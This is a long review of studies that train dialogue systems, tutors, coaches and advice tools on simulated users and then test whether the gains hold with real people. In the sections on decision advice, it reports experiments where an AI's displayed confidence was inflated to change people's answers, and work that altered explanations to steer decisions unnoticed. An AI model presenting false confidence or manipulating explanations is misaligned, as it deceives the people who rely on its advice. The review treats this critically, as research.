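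The best policy from the learned simulator led the best from the rule-based one by 3.4 points, with a rough 95% interval of −1.4 to 8.2. Combining the two policies from each simulator gives about the same lead, with an interval of −0.2 to 6.9, so the learned simulator was probably better. People also judged their own success, and the earlier calls suggest they probably missed some failures.

The policies differed much more with the learned simulator than with people. One policy of each kind succeeded in 98.0% and 71.5% of conversations with the simulator, but the same two succeeded in 91.8% and 90.0% with people. This may be partly because people received only goals that the database could satisfy, while a simulated user sometimes had to give up on one kind of restaurant and ask for another.

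A larger comparison a year later favoured rule-based simulators. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulators for finding and booking restaurants. Three followed a rule-based agenda, and three learned from recorded conversations what the user would do next. To produce sentences, some simulators filled in templates, some retrieved sentences that real users had written, and others generated new ones. The researchers trained a system with each simulator, tested every system on all six simulators, and had 100 people try each system.

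| Simulator used in training | Success on its own simulator | Average success on all six | Problem solved, according to people | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 4.29 |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% | 4.52 |
| Rules, generated sentences | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% | 4.38 |
| Learned, templates | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 3.87 |
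| Learned, retrieved sentences | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% | 4.23 |
| Learned, generated sentences | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% | 3.42 |

The people's column counts a partly solved problem as half solved. The system that did best with people came fifth on its own simulator but first in the cross-simulator test. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the match between the systems' ranking with people and their ranking on their own simulators was 0.14, compared with 0.83 for their average ranking across simulators. Six systems are too few for a precise estimate, but testing on several simulators was clearly more informative here than testing each system on its own. It still exaggerated some differences, since the system trained with learned behaviour and retrieved sentences averaged 57.3% in simulation but 82.3% with people.

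Shi and colleagues think the learned simulators did worse because they kept to the most common paths through a conversation. The rules made simulated users ask whether anything else was available, but the learned simulators seldom did, so a system trained with them was less prepared when a real person asked. Retrieved sentences probably helped for a similar reason, since they exposed the system to more ways of saying the same thing.

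How realistic a simulator seemed also didn't reliably predict how well the system trained with it would do with people. Ten volunteers read simulated conversations and gave the highest overall score, 4.74 out of 5, to the simulator with learned behaviour and templates, but the system trained with it ranked fifth with people. The simulator used to train the best system scored 3.74.

All six systems used the same human-written templates for their sentences, yet people's scores for how natural the sentences sounded ranged from 3.59 to 4.33. Shi and colleagues suspect that people judged the sentences partly by how well the system had helped them.

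### How far success fell, and which systems stayed ahead

Success rates usually fell when people replaced the simulator, but the ranking of the systems sometimes stayed the same. In *Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained four agents to book cinema tickets, using the kind of simulated customer that Li and colleagues had built in 2016. People then tried the agents without knowing which one they were using. All four succeeded less often than in simulation, but their ranking didn't change, and the best agent's success rate fell the least. People could abandon a conversation that seemed hopeless, and this counted as a failure.

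In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulator with people during training and allowed 200 human interactions per run. One agent learned only from its conversations with people, and by the end it succeeded 54.0% of the time. A second agent also used its conversations to train a simulator, which it then practised on, and it reached 66.9%. A third, which could also use some of its 200 interactions to watch a person do the agent's job, reached 76.3%.

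The 13-point difference between the first two suggests that adding simulated practice to a limited number of real conversations can help. This result favours simulation more than Suh and colleagues' WildBench result, where fixed real conversations worked about as well as simulation. However, Zhang and colleagues ran each training method only twice, and they don't make clear whether the final success rates came from people or simulated users.

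The ranking held up less well in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, where Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested 16 systems on an agenda-based simulator and five of them on people. Most of these systems had not been trained on the simulator, so the study shows how well simulated tests predict human results rather than how well training transfers. The tasks were also harder, and two-thirds combined several searches, such as for a restaurant and a train.

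The best system in simulation was also the best with people, but its success rate fell from 80.9% to 62%. The success rates of three others fell by more than half, including one that dropped from 40.4% to 14%. The weakest of the five in simulation barely changed, going from 27.8% to 27%, which moved it up to second place. With only 100 people per system, its lead over the next two, both at 23%, could be due to chance. But a developer who trusted the simulator would have rejected it in favour of the system that fell to 14%, which helped about half as many people.

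The winning system's policy was a set of hand-written rules. When Takanobu and colleagues replaced these with a policy learned by reinforcement learning and changed nothing else, success in simulation fell to 54.1%. They did not test that version with people. Even so, a learned policy can beat a random one by a wide margin and still do worse than careful rules.

### What still applies to language-model assistants

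People still overlook failures about as often as callers did in 2011, judging by Zhou and colleagues' 2026 customer-service experiment. Cross-simulator tests still often identify the better policy but exaggerate its lead, as Suh and colleagues found in 2026.

The advantage of simulators based on real conversations is less consistent. It appeared in 2009 and probably in 2018, was reversed in 2019, and appeared again with the fine-tuned simulator of 2026. Shi and colleagues' explanation for their own result might account for all of these findings. A simulator helps if it creates the situations that real users create, and recordings are a good source of those situations unless the simulator learns only the most common ones.

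The large early gains are a poor guide to what training can achieve now. Even a crude simulator can greatly improve a policy that starts with random choices, but today's training has to improve on base assistants that can already hold a sensible conversation.

Training with people instead of simulators would also be much harder now. One thousand calls were enough to train a policy that chose among 16 kinds of action, but a language model chooses every word, and training one can take tens of thousands of conversations.

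The biggest difference is how these experiments defined success. A task sheet told participants which food or part of town to ask for, and the system succeeded if it found a match. That makes these experiments most comparable to the photograph task. Participants didn't have to work out what they wanted or eat at the restaurant. A slot-filling system would still count as successful if a real customer asked for the cheapest place in town and later regretted it.

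## Have tutors, health assistants and helpers in shared tasks been tested on the people they are meant for?

A tutor succeeds if its pupils can later solve problems without it, and a health coach succeeds if its clients change their habits. Few developers who train such assistants on simulated people have checked for either result. Expert players, not learners, rated a chess tutor trained on a simulated pupil, and a language model graded a health coach trained on a simulated client. Google has tested its medical assistant AMIE with real patients, but we can't tell how much training on simulated patients helped. The most direct evidence comes from the game Minecraft, where people needed fewer actions to build a house with help from an assistant trained on simulated builders.

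### A chess tutor with a simulated pupil

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained a language model to explain chess mistakes. Each round of training starts from a position in which a real player on the website Lichess made a bad move. The tutor writes an explanation, and a simulated pupil reads it and picks a new move. The reward depends on how much better the new move is than the old one, according to the chess program Stockfish:

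*r* = tanh(*Δ* / 500) × *style* × *accuracy*

*Δ* is the improvement in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), capped at 1,500 in either direction. The tanh function flattens the scale, so a huge improvement is rewarded only slightly more than a large one. The style factor is close to 1 if the explanation teaches by asking questions (the Socratic method) and smaller otherwise. The accuracy factor shrinks if the explanation describes the board incorrectly, for example by mentioning a piece that isn't there.

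Suppose the pupil's new move is 400 centipawns better, which alone would give a reward of 0.66. If the program that classifies explanations gives this one a 70% chance of being Socratic, the style factor is 0.55. A weighted error probability of 0.1 gives an accuracy factor of 0.74. Multiplying by both factors reduces the reward to 0.27.

The simulated pupil is a small language model fine-tuned on 100,000 records from 100 players, so it learned from real moves how people play on their own. Versions fitted to individual players predicted their player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role.

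The simulated pupil's reactions to advice are much less realistic. Lichess records contain no coaching, so a language model wrote the explanations used in training, and Stockfish supplied the move the pupil was supposed to choose afterwards. The simulator therefore learned that pupils find the best move after receiving an explanation, without any data on how real players respond to one.

In tests, the individual versions did so 91% of the time. The figure was over 99% when the explanation stated the correction and 76% when it consisted only of questions. Real pupils probably misunderstand more often.

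A pupil who plays the move the tutor has just recommended may also have learned nothing. The style factor reduces the tutor's reward for giving the answer away, but the reward never depends on whether the pupil can later solve a position alone.

Eight competitive chess players rated the explanations without knowing which tutor had written them. They provided 74 sets of ratings covering 30 positions.

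| Tutor | No seriously misleading error | Teaching quality (1 to 5) | Fit for a pupil who likes questions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor came first on all three measures, but its biggest leads were in accuracy and fit, which its training rewarded directly. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 was rewarded only for the pupil's new move, so the comparison doesn't show that the simulated pupil caused the StudentSim tutor's lead.

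Yang and colleagues count the two extra factors as a benefit of their simulator because they calculate both from its internal states, which aren't available for GPT-5.4. But they trained the style factor to copy a simple word-frequency classifier, which they could also have used to score the other tutor's explanations.

On teaching quality, the fairest of the three measures, the gain over the original tutor was only 0.32 points, and 0.14 among the three strongest players.

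No learner used any of these tutors. Strong players are good at spotting a false claim about a position, but they don't need the explanation themselves and may find it hard to judge whether a beginner could follow it.

### Have any learners done better on a test?

No trial seems to have measured yet what people learned from a conversational tutor trained on simulated pupils. The closest is a school trial in Taipei, in which an algorithm used simulated students to choose practice problems. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was part of a five-month Python programming course.

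All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, GPT-4o instructed not to give away answers. Half of them, chosen at random, got their practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, the algorithm chose how hard the next problem should be.

The simulated student in this algorithm doesn't talk. It is an equation for how many serious attempts a student will need to solve a standard problem:

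*n*ₜ₊₁ = *c* + (*n*ₜ − *c*) × e^(−*τ*(1.2 + *d*))

Here *n*ₜ is the number of attempts the student needs now, *c* is the number they would still need after a lot of practice, *τ* is their learning speed, and *d* is the difficulty of the next problem, from 0 to 3. For a student who needs 4.5 attempts, with *c* = 1.5 and *τ* = 0.2, the model predicts 3.9 attempts after an easy problem and 2.8 after a very hard one.

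The algorithm estimated each student's values from their earlier work, using a language model to count the serious attempts and assess the student's chats with the tutor. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem from the best one. After each problem, it updated its estimates and planned again.

At the end, 770 students took a written exam without digital devices. Those whose problems the algorithm had chosen scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (rough 95% interval, 0.02 to 0.28). That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

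This is much more convincing than a rating, because real students did better on a test they took alone. But it supports a narrower claim, since the simulated students helped plan the order of problems and did not teach the chatbot how to talk. The study also compared the planned order only with a fixed one, so a simple rule, such as setting a harder problem after two quick successes, might have worked just as well.

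The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gain came from students spending more time and making more attempts. They caution that this part of the analysis can't prove a cause, because they did not assign study time at random.

Other trials show that researchers can measure learning from a conversational tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the company Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a model fine-tuned for teaching, involving 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils helped by the model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors.

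*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a test modelled on the GRE, a US graduate school admissions exam. The gains from AI and human tutoring were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, which the researchers counted as equivalent.

Neither trial shows whether training tutors on simulated pupils helps. The tutors in StudentBench were existing models given one prompt for planning lessons and another for teaching. The British trial compared LearnLM with human tutors, not with the same model before its training. But either design would suit the chess tutor. One group of learners could solve positions alone before and after using it, and another group could do the same with the version from before reinforcement learning.

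### A health coach and a difficult client

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coach trained for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change a habit. A remark like "I'd have more energy if I walked to work" is called change talk, and "I'm too tired in the evenings" is sustain talk.

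At a chosen point in a practice conversation, the coach writes several possible replies. The simulated client answers each reply in several ways, and the conversation branches with each answer. An LLM judge scores every reply by the coach from 1 to 5 on three skills: encouraging change talk, responding to sustain talk, and empathy.

As in CollabLLM's training, a reply's total score also depends on how later replies score. If later scores count 80% as much as the current one, an open question that scores 3 and leads to replies averaging 4 gets 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, while advice that scores 4 but leads to replies averaging 2 gets 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6. The coach learns to prefer one reply over another only if it is at least as good on all three skills and better on at least one, so gains in the other skills can't make up for a loss of empathy.

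Unusually, the simulated client learns too, with the preferences reversed, so it becomes more likely to say whatever makes the coach perform worse. As the coach gets better at handling one kind of resistance, the client shifts to a different kind.

This gives the coach practice it would rarely get from a polite role-played user. But the simulated client learns to be difficult for this coach, and real clients may be difficult in other ways. The simulated client can also state a plan to exercise without having to carry it out.

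In tests with several kinds of challenging client, the trained coach scored higher than carefully prompted language models and a coach trained only on examples. The LLM judge also gave these scores. People took part as judges, ranking replies without knowing their source, and their preferences closely matched the LLM judge's.

That agreement makes the scores more credible as a measure of coaching technique, but the evaluation didn't measure whether anyone's habits or health improved.

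### AMIE with actors and with patients

Tests of AMIE, Google's system for medical consultations, have come closer to its intended users. According to *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), AMIE learned partly through self-play, in which language models act out consultations and automated feedback helps the system improve. The developers used these simulated consultations to train AMIE on many more specialties and medical situations.

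AMIE's first test with people resembled a practical exam for medical students. Actors playing patients had text consultations with AMIE and with primary care doctors, in random order. AMIE diagnosed the cases more accurately than the doctors, who were at some disadvantage because they weren't used to consulting by text.

An actor playing a patient can report whether a doctor seemed to listen, and diagnostic accuracy is easy to score because the right answer is known in advance. But the actor isn't ill, so the study can't measure whether patients get better or worse. Real patients may also forget symptoms, mention them in a confusing order, or be too frightened to bring them up.

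*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic. No conversation had to stop for safety reasons, and patients viewed AI more positively afterwards. The researchers judged the quality of AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans by reviewing medical records.

Patients therefore judged the conversation, and their safety was one of the outcomes. The feasibility study wasn't designed to test whether AMIE made them healthier. The researchers recorded AMIE's treatment plans for evaluation but did not show them directly to patients or their doctors, so the plans were unlikely to affect anyone's care.

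Neither study isolates the effect of training on simulated patients. The exam compared AMIE with doctors, and by the time of the clinic study, AMIE had learned from extensive clinician feedback as well as simulated conversations.

### An assistant that speaks without being asked

A proactive assistant offers help without being asked, for example by suggesting a reminder while its user is cooking. Much of its value depends on avoiding unwelcome interruptions. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such an assistant on the reactions of 1,000 invented people whose ages, jobs and other characteristics matched American census statistics.

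GPT-4.1 wrote a week's activities for each of these invented people, then played the person reacting to the assistant's suggestions. This produced about 100,000 examples, each containing a situation, a preference and the reply the person would have liked. A small language model learned to imitate those replies and to recognise which kinds of preference mattered, such as timing or how much the assistant should do without permission. In a second stage, the assistant adjusts to its own user's feedback.

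In simulation, the assistant correctly spoke up or kept quiet at 14% of moments before the first stage and 82% after it. The trained assistant got the timing right 88% of the time when GPT-4.1 played the user, but only 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1. It may therefore have learned timing that suits GPT-4.1 more than it suits people. Using 1,000 invented people instead of 100 did not improve timing further.

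Xuan and colleagues then showed each of 34 people storyboards of ten everyday situations and asked them to choose the more appropriate of two replies. They chose the personalised assistant's reply 62% of the time. Treating the 340 choices as independent gives a 95% interval of about 57 to 67%, but the true uncertainty is larger because each person made ten choices.

Participants judged replies that the assistant had tailored to invented people rather than to them, and they knew nothing about those people's preferences. They could judge whether a reply suited the situation, but not whether it suited the person it was for. The 62% also doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated training, because the comparison was with a non-personalised assistant.

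In a second experiment, the same people gave feedback on ten storyboard interactions. Some had an assistant that adapted to their feedback, some had one that never changed, and others alternated between the two. The adaptive assistant got higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction.

These participants did judge replies meant for them, but each group had only about 11 people, and the experiment tested adaptation rather than training on simulated people. Neither experiment had an assistant interrupt people at work or at dinner, when bad timing would matter.

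### Partners in a kitchen and on a building site

In games, researchers can directly observe whether a partner helps. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and must coordinate. They trained some AI partners only with other AI players, and others with a model that imitated recorded human play.

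AI partners trained with copies of themselves worked together very well, since each could rely on the other to play the same way. When paired with a model of human play, they did much worse than partners trained with that model. They also did worse with real people, but by a smaller margin. The partners trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what the human player was doing.

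The effect may be weaker because the imitation models captured only part of how people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared people with the models on measures such as each player's share of the soup deliveries. People divided the work in ways that the models never did.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a much larger task, building houses in Minecraft. Only the builder can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to work it out from what the builder does. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them adds a point, and each mistake subtracts one, so the assistant gains nothing by pleasing the builder with the wrong house.

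AssistanceZero learned to predict the hidden plan and the builder's next action, and to use these predictions to plan its own actions. For example, it can dig out the foundations once the builder has outlined them. If it builds the walls too high and the builder removes one block, it removes the rest of that row.

The team based their simulated builder on 18 recorded sessions with five people. A model that only imitated these people was too slow, completing 41% of a house in ten minutes, while people completed 80%. A model built only to score points finished the whole house. A combination of the two completed 75%, and the team chose it to train the assistant.

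They also tested each assistant with simulated builders it hadn't trained with. The assistants trained with builders that only tried to score points did worst. Similarly, training a writing assistant with role-played users worked less well than training it with fine-tuned ones.

Sixteen people then each did a practice round and built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. The order was random, and nobody was told which assistant they had.

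| Help | Actions by the simulated builder | Share of the house built by the assistant, in simulation | Helpfulness according to people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Assistant trained by imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The human ratings have 90% intervals of 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, so AssistanceZero's lead over the imitation assistant is unlikely to be due to chance. People also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. This task outcome shows a benefit to the people who did the building.

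The imitation assistant first learned to predict a simulated builder's moves from 10,000 recorded builds, then learned to copy the expert human helper. Both assistants had therefore learned from simulated builders, but only AssistanceZero had practised helping one. Practice may not explain the whole difference between them, because they also used different learning methods.

As in the photograph task, participants worked from a plan that someone else had chosen, so the study doesn't show how well the assistant would help a builder who changed their mind halfway through.

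### Which areas have evidence from the people meant to benefit?

Helpers in shared tasks have been tested with people. Players worked better with partners trained on models of human play, although the studies were small and took place in games. Students learned more when an algorithm used simulated students to plan their practice, but there is no comparable evidence for tutors that practise conversation on simulated students. Patients have used AMIE and were comfortable with it, but this does not show whether training on simulated consultations improved their care. There is no evidence from clients for the health coach, and the only evidence for the proactive assistant is opinions about storyboards.

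## Do people decide better when advice is trained on a model of how they respond to it?

When a question has a known right answer, researchers can count how often people decide correctly after receiving advice. In several such experiments, people decided better after researchers fitted the advice to a model of human behaviour. This model is a much simpler simulated user than those in the earlier experiments. It writes no messages and predicts only reactions, such as whether a person will change their answer after seeing the advice. People's accuracy mostly rose by a few percentage points, but in one study the researchers achieved this by making the advice look more certain than it was.

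### Predicting who will change their answer

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. People had to identify the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether someone described in census data had a high income.

Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale between the two answers, placing it closer to one end the surer they were of that answer. A marker on the same scale then showed the AI's advice, and they could adjust their pointer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right.

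The researchers first recorded how 246 people responded to this advice. Depending on the task, people moved their pointer only 35 to 56% of the time. This fits a two-stage account proposed in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), in which a person first decides whether to use the advice and then how far to move. The researchers fitted a small neural network to each stage, giving it the person's first answer, the advice, and background details such as age and education. Among people whose data the researchers had not used to fit the networks, the second network explained 73% of the variation in how far they moved.

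The next step was to change the confidence people saw:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*αa* + *β*)))

Here *a* is the AI's real confidence in the answer it favours, written as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong), and *c* is the confidence people see. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, people see the AI's real confidence. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, a real confidence of 50% appears as 73%, 75% appears as 89%, and 90% appears as 96%. The formula never changes which answer the advice favours.

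A program then applied the formula to the recorded cases, used the two networks to predict each person's final answer, and adjusted *α* and *β* to bring those predictions as close as possible to the correct answers. The resulting *β* was large, so even advice barely better than a coin toss looked fairly confident.

### Why an exaggeration can help

Suppose Ana must date 100 paintings. She feels 70% sure of every answer but gets only 60 right. The AI's confidence is 75% on each painting, and it gets 75 right. Ana follows its advice only when the confidence it shows is more than 10 percentage points above her own.

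If the marker shows the true 75%, Ana keeps all her own answers and gets 60 right. If it shows a false 81%, she follows the AI every time and gets 75 right, 15 more. Vodrahalli and colleagues analyse a similar case mathematically and find that the best exaggeration is the smallest one that makes the person change their answer. A larger one only makes the person too confident in the answers that turn out wrong.

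The same adjustment would hurt Ana on paintings where the AI is right only 55% of the time, because she would get five fewer answers right by following its advice. In the mathematical analysis, the best policy therefore leaves very low-confidence advice unchanged. The formula in the experiment couldn't do this, because *β* raises the confidence of all advice, good or bad.

Ana's example also has an honest solution. If someone showed her that she is right only 60% of the time and she adjusted her confidence to match, the true 75% would be enough to persuade her. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) predicts gains from changing people's confidence in themselves, but the prediction unrealistically assumes perfect control over how confident they feel.

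### What new participants did

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the altered advice on 200 new people in the United States, 50 for each task, and on 100 in Britain. About half saw the advice with its real confidence, and half saw it with the altered confidence. They later repeated the painting task with 100 more Americans, some of whom saw other kinds of altered advice. The table shows how many percentage points higher the figures were with the altered advice.

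| Test | Accuracy of the advice | Final accuracy | How often people moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all tasks | 79% | +1.9 | +9.1 |
| Simulation, better advice | 85% | +3.1 | +11.1 |
| People in Britain, paintings | 90% | +8.5 | +10.1 |
| People in Britain, cities | 87% | +1.7 | +16.9 |
| Americans in the repeat test, paintings | 90% | +3.5 | +12 |

In the main American test, accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks, and people changed their answers 3.3 percentage points more often on average. The accuracy gain in the American and British tests combined is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.009).

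These gains look at least as large with people as in simulation, unlike those in the image experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues. But the advice was more accurate in the tests with people than in the main simulation, because the researchers had stopped adding random errors to it. Each British group also had only about 25 people, and by a rough estimate chance could shift the difference between two groups by 4 points either way. The result for paintings is probably real, but the one for cities could be due to chance.

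The repeat test raises doubts about how much the fitted model contributed. One group saw a marker that was always near the end of the scale, which made all advice look very sure, whatever the AI's real confidence. After an adjustment for differences in people's first answers, advice raised this group's accuracy by 29.1 points, compared with 28.5 for the fitted formula and 19.0 for the real confidence. The useful discovery may just have been that people underuse good advice, though with about 25 people per group, the test can't rule out a moderate difference between the always-sure group and the formula group.

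### The case against a false number

One objection is that the altered display misinforms people. Ana comes to believe that her answers have an 81% chance of being right when the chance is 75%. That matters whenever she acts on the number. For example, a doctor who orders a second test unless she is at least 80% sure would skip the test because of the exaggeration.

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and don't recommend the method for practical use. In partial defence, they suggest that people are bad at interpreting probabilities, so showing a higher number may help them give a real 70% the weight it deserves. This may be true of the average participant, but someone who interprets probabilities correctly just gets a wrong figure. The participants also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't notice the exaggeration and start discounting it, as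 regular users might.

In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), however, people had trouble noticing that an AI's stated confidence was wrong. They relied too much on an overconfident AI and did worse than people with a calibrated one.

Both results can be right, because exaggerating the AI's confidence helps only if people would otherwise ignore advice much better than their own judgement. In the painting task, the AI was right 90% of the time and people on their own 64%. Vodrahalli and colleagues found smaller gains in the sarcasm and income tasks, where the AI was right 78% of the time and people 70 to 73%. If people already follow an AI readily, or it is hardly better than they are, exaggerating its confidence mostly leads them to accept more mistakes.

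Someone can also use a model of how people respond to advice to steer them towards bad decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, modelled how people combine an AI's recommendations with its explanations, then altered the explanations to steer people towards particular decisions. This worked whether the purpose was good or bad, and people often noticed nothing wrong.

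### Training an assistant to sound as sure as it should

Advice can lead to better decisions without overstating confidence. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a language model to sound sure when right and unsure when wrong. It practised on a simulated listener, a second language model that accepted or rejected its answers to trivia questions. The researchers removed the answer from the text, so the listener had to judge by the wording.

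The assistant wrote ten replies to each question. Training favoured replies equally when the listener accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one. Replies ranked lower when the listener rejected a correct answer, and lowest when the listener accepted a wrong one. This discouraged the assistant from sounding convincing when it was wrong.

Five people then accepted or rejected the original and trained models' answers to 100 questions. The researchers left out questions whose answers these people already knew.

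| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were correct, simulated listener | 56% | 69% |
| Accepted answers that were correct, people | 49% | 64% |
| Correct answers that were accepted, simulated listener | 76% | 55% |
| Correct answers that were accepted, people | 84% | 81% |

The improvement in the first two rows carried over fully to real people. The simulated listener also rejected many more correct answers with the trained model, but people rejected hardly any more. The published counts imply that people made the right choice, accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, in 52% of cases with the original model and 69% with the trained one.

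Five people are too few to represent users in general. The human test also left out a version trained only to answer correctly, so it doesn't show how much the simulated listener added. When the simulated listener was the judge, that version did worse than the full method.

The trained model was also sometimes rude. It once backed up a correct answer about Pearl Harbor with "Duh", and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may not enjoy working with it.

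### Advice that appears only when it should help

Another way to avoid distorting the numbers is to change only when they are shown. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 people. Each participant assessed 50 American defendants, estimating how likely each defendant was to miss their trial or be arrested again if released before it. The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do.

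Participants always made their own estimate first. A program then decided whether to show them a risk algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained the program to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person, using 6,250 estimates that 250 earlier participants had made without help. They enlarged the training data with slightly altered copies of the defendants' data and with simulated estimates, which made up half the final set. The program predicts people's errors but not their reactions to advice, so it models the user less fully than Vodrahalli and colleagues' networks do.

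The experiment had five treatments. In the table, the linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, which penalizes large errors more. If someone estimates a 30% risk for a defendant who then causes no trouble, the error is 0.3 and the scores are 0.70 and 0.91. The last column covers cases where the advice differed from a person's own estimate, and shows how often people adopted the advice exactly.

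| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| At random, about 30% of the time | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.622 | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72% |

Selective advice beat constant advice on both scores. The lead was clear on the linear score but small on the quadratic one (0.011, with a rough 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.020). The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80, so people with selective advice did better than it on one measure and worse on the other. The last row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

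The messages also differed. People given selective advice read that their own estimate was likely to have a high error, while people given random advice saw only the algorithm's estimate. The stronger wording may have helped, but it can't explain most of why people followed the advice, since they adopted the neutral random advice almost as often. Noti and Chen think people pay more attention to advice when it is rare. Among people given random advice, those who happened to get less of it followed it more closely.

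Constant advice also changed how people judged for themselves. Participants who got no advice estimated a risk of zero about 10% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never estimated zero, and people who saw its estimate every time almost never did either. People who got selective advice still gave estimates of zero.

Whether the decisions were better also depends on which mistakes matter most. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as a high-risk rating. For every 1,000 defendants like those in the study, people with selective advice would wrongly rate about 100 fewer as high-risk than people with constant advice, but would miss about 30 more who went on to break their release terms. A judge might reject that trade-off even though the scores improved. The participants were online workers, not judges.

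Noti and Chen kept the program that decides when to advise separate from the algorithm that estimates the risk, so that training can't distort the estimates to influence people. But someone who took silence as approval of their own estimate would often be wrong. The program showed no advice for about 63% of estimates, and in roughly one in five of those cases the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person.

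### Learning from records of people instead of a simulator

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) chose not to simulate users in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that researchers still understand too little about how people use AI advice, so a simulator would probably contain wrong assumptions and produce bad policies. For example, researchers once assumed that explanations would help people judge when to trust an AI, but explanations generally don't help with this.

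The team instead recorded 142 people choosing between two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. The type of help people got varied randomly by topic: none, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. From these records, the team trained one policy to pick the help that led to the most correct answers, and another to pick the help that best prepared people to answer later questions without help. Each policy had one version for people who enjoy mental effort and one for people who enjoy it less.

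They then tested the policies on new people, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, people made more correct choices with the accuracy policy than when they always got a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, the policy also beat always giving an explanation and choosing the help at random. These results held for both kinds of people.

Learning was much harder to improve. In the first experiment, people who get less enjoyment from mental effort learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but the second experiment did not reproduce this. Buçinca and colleagues think the records held only a weak signal about learning, and that none of the four kinds of help taught people reliably. An answer to the current question gives immediate feedback on the help, while learning was measured only by a few questions at the end.

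An important weakness of the gain in accuracy is that the policy received a signal for whether the AI's recommendation was correct, so it could hide the wrong ones. Real systems can only estimate this. In the first experiment, the AI was right 71% of the time, while people who enjoy mental effort got 59% right alone and 75% with the policy. They would have got about 88% if they had followed every correct recommendation and done as well as usual on the remaining questions, so the policy used only part of its large advantage. The gap between the last two rows of Noti and Chen's table gives some idea of how much it helps to know in advance whether a recommendation is correct.

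### Should people get advice they didn't ask for?

People can also decide for themselves when to see advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a learned policy in two studies with 545 people in total. Participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or sorted blurry images into 16 categories. The AI suggested a label for emails and a short list of likely categories for images. Its advice was available for at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items.

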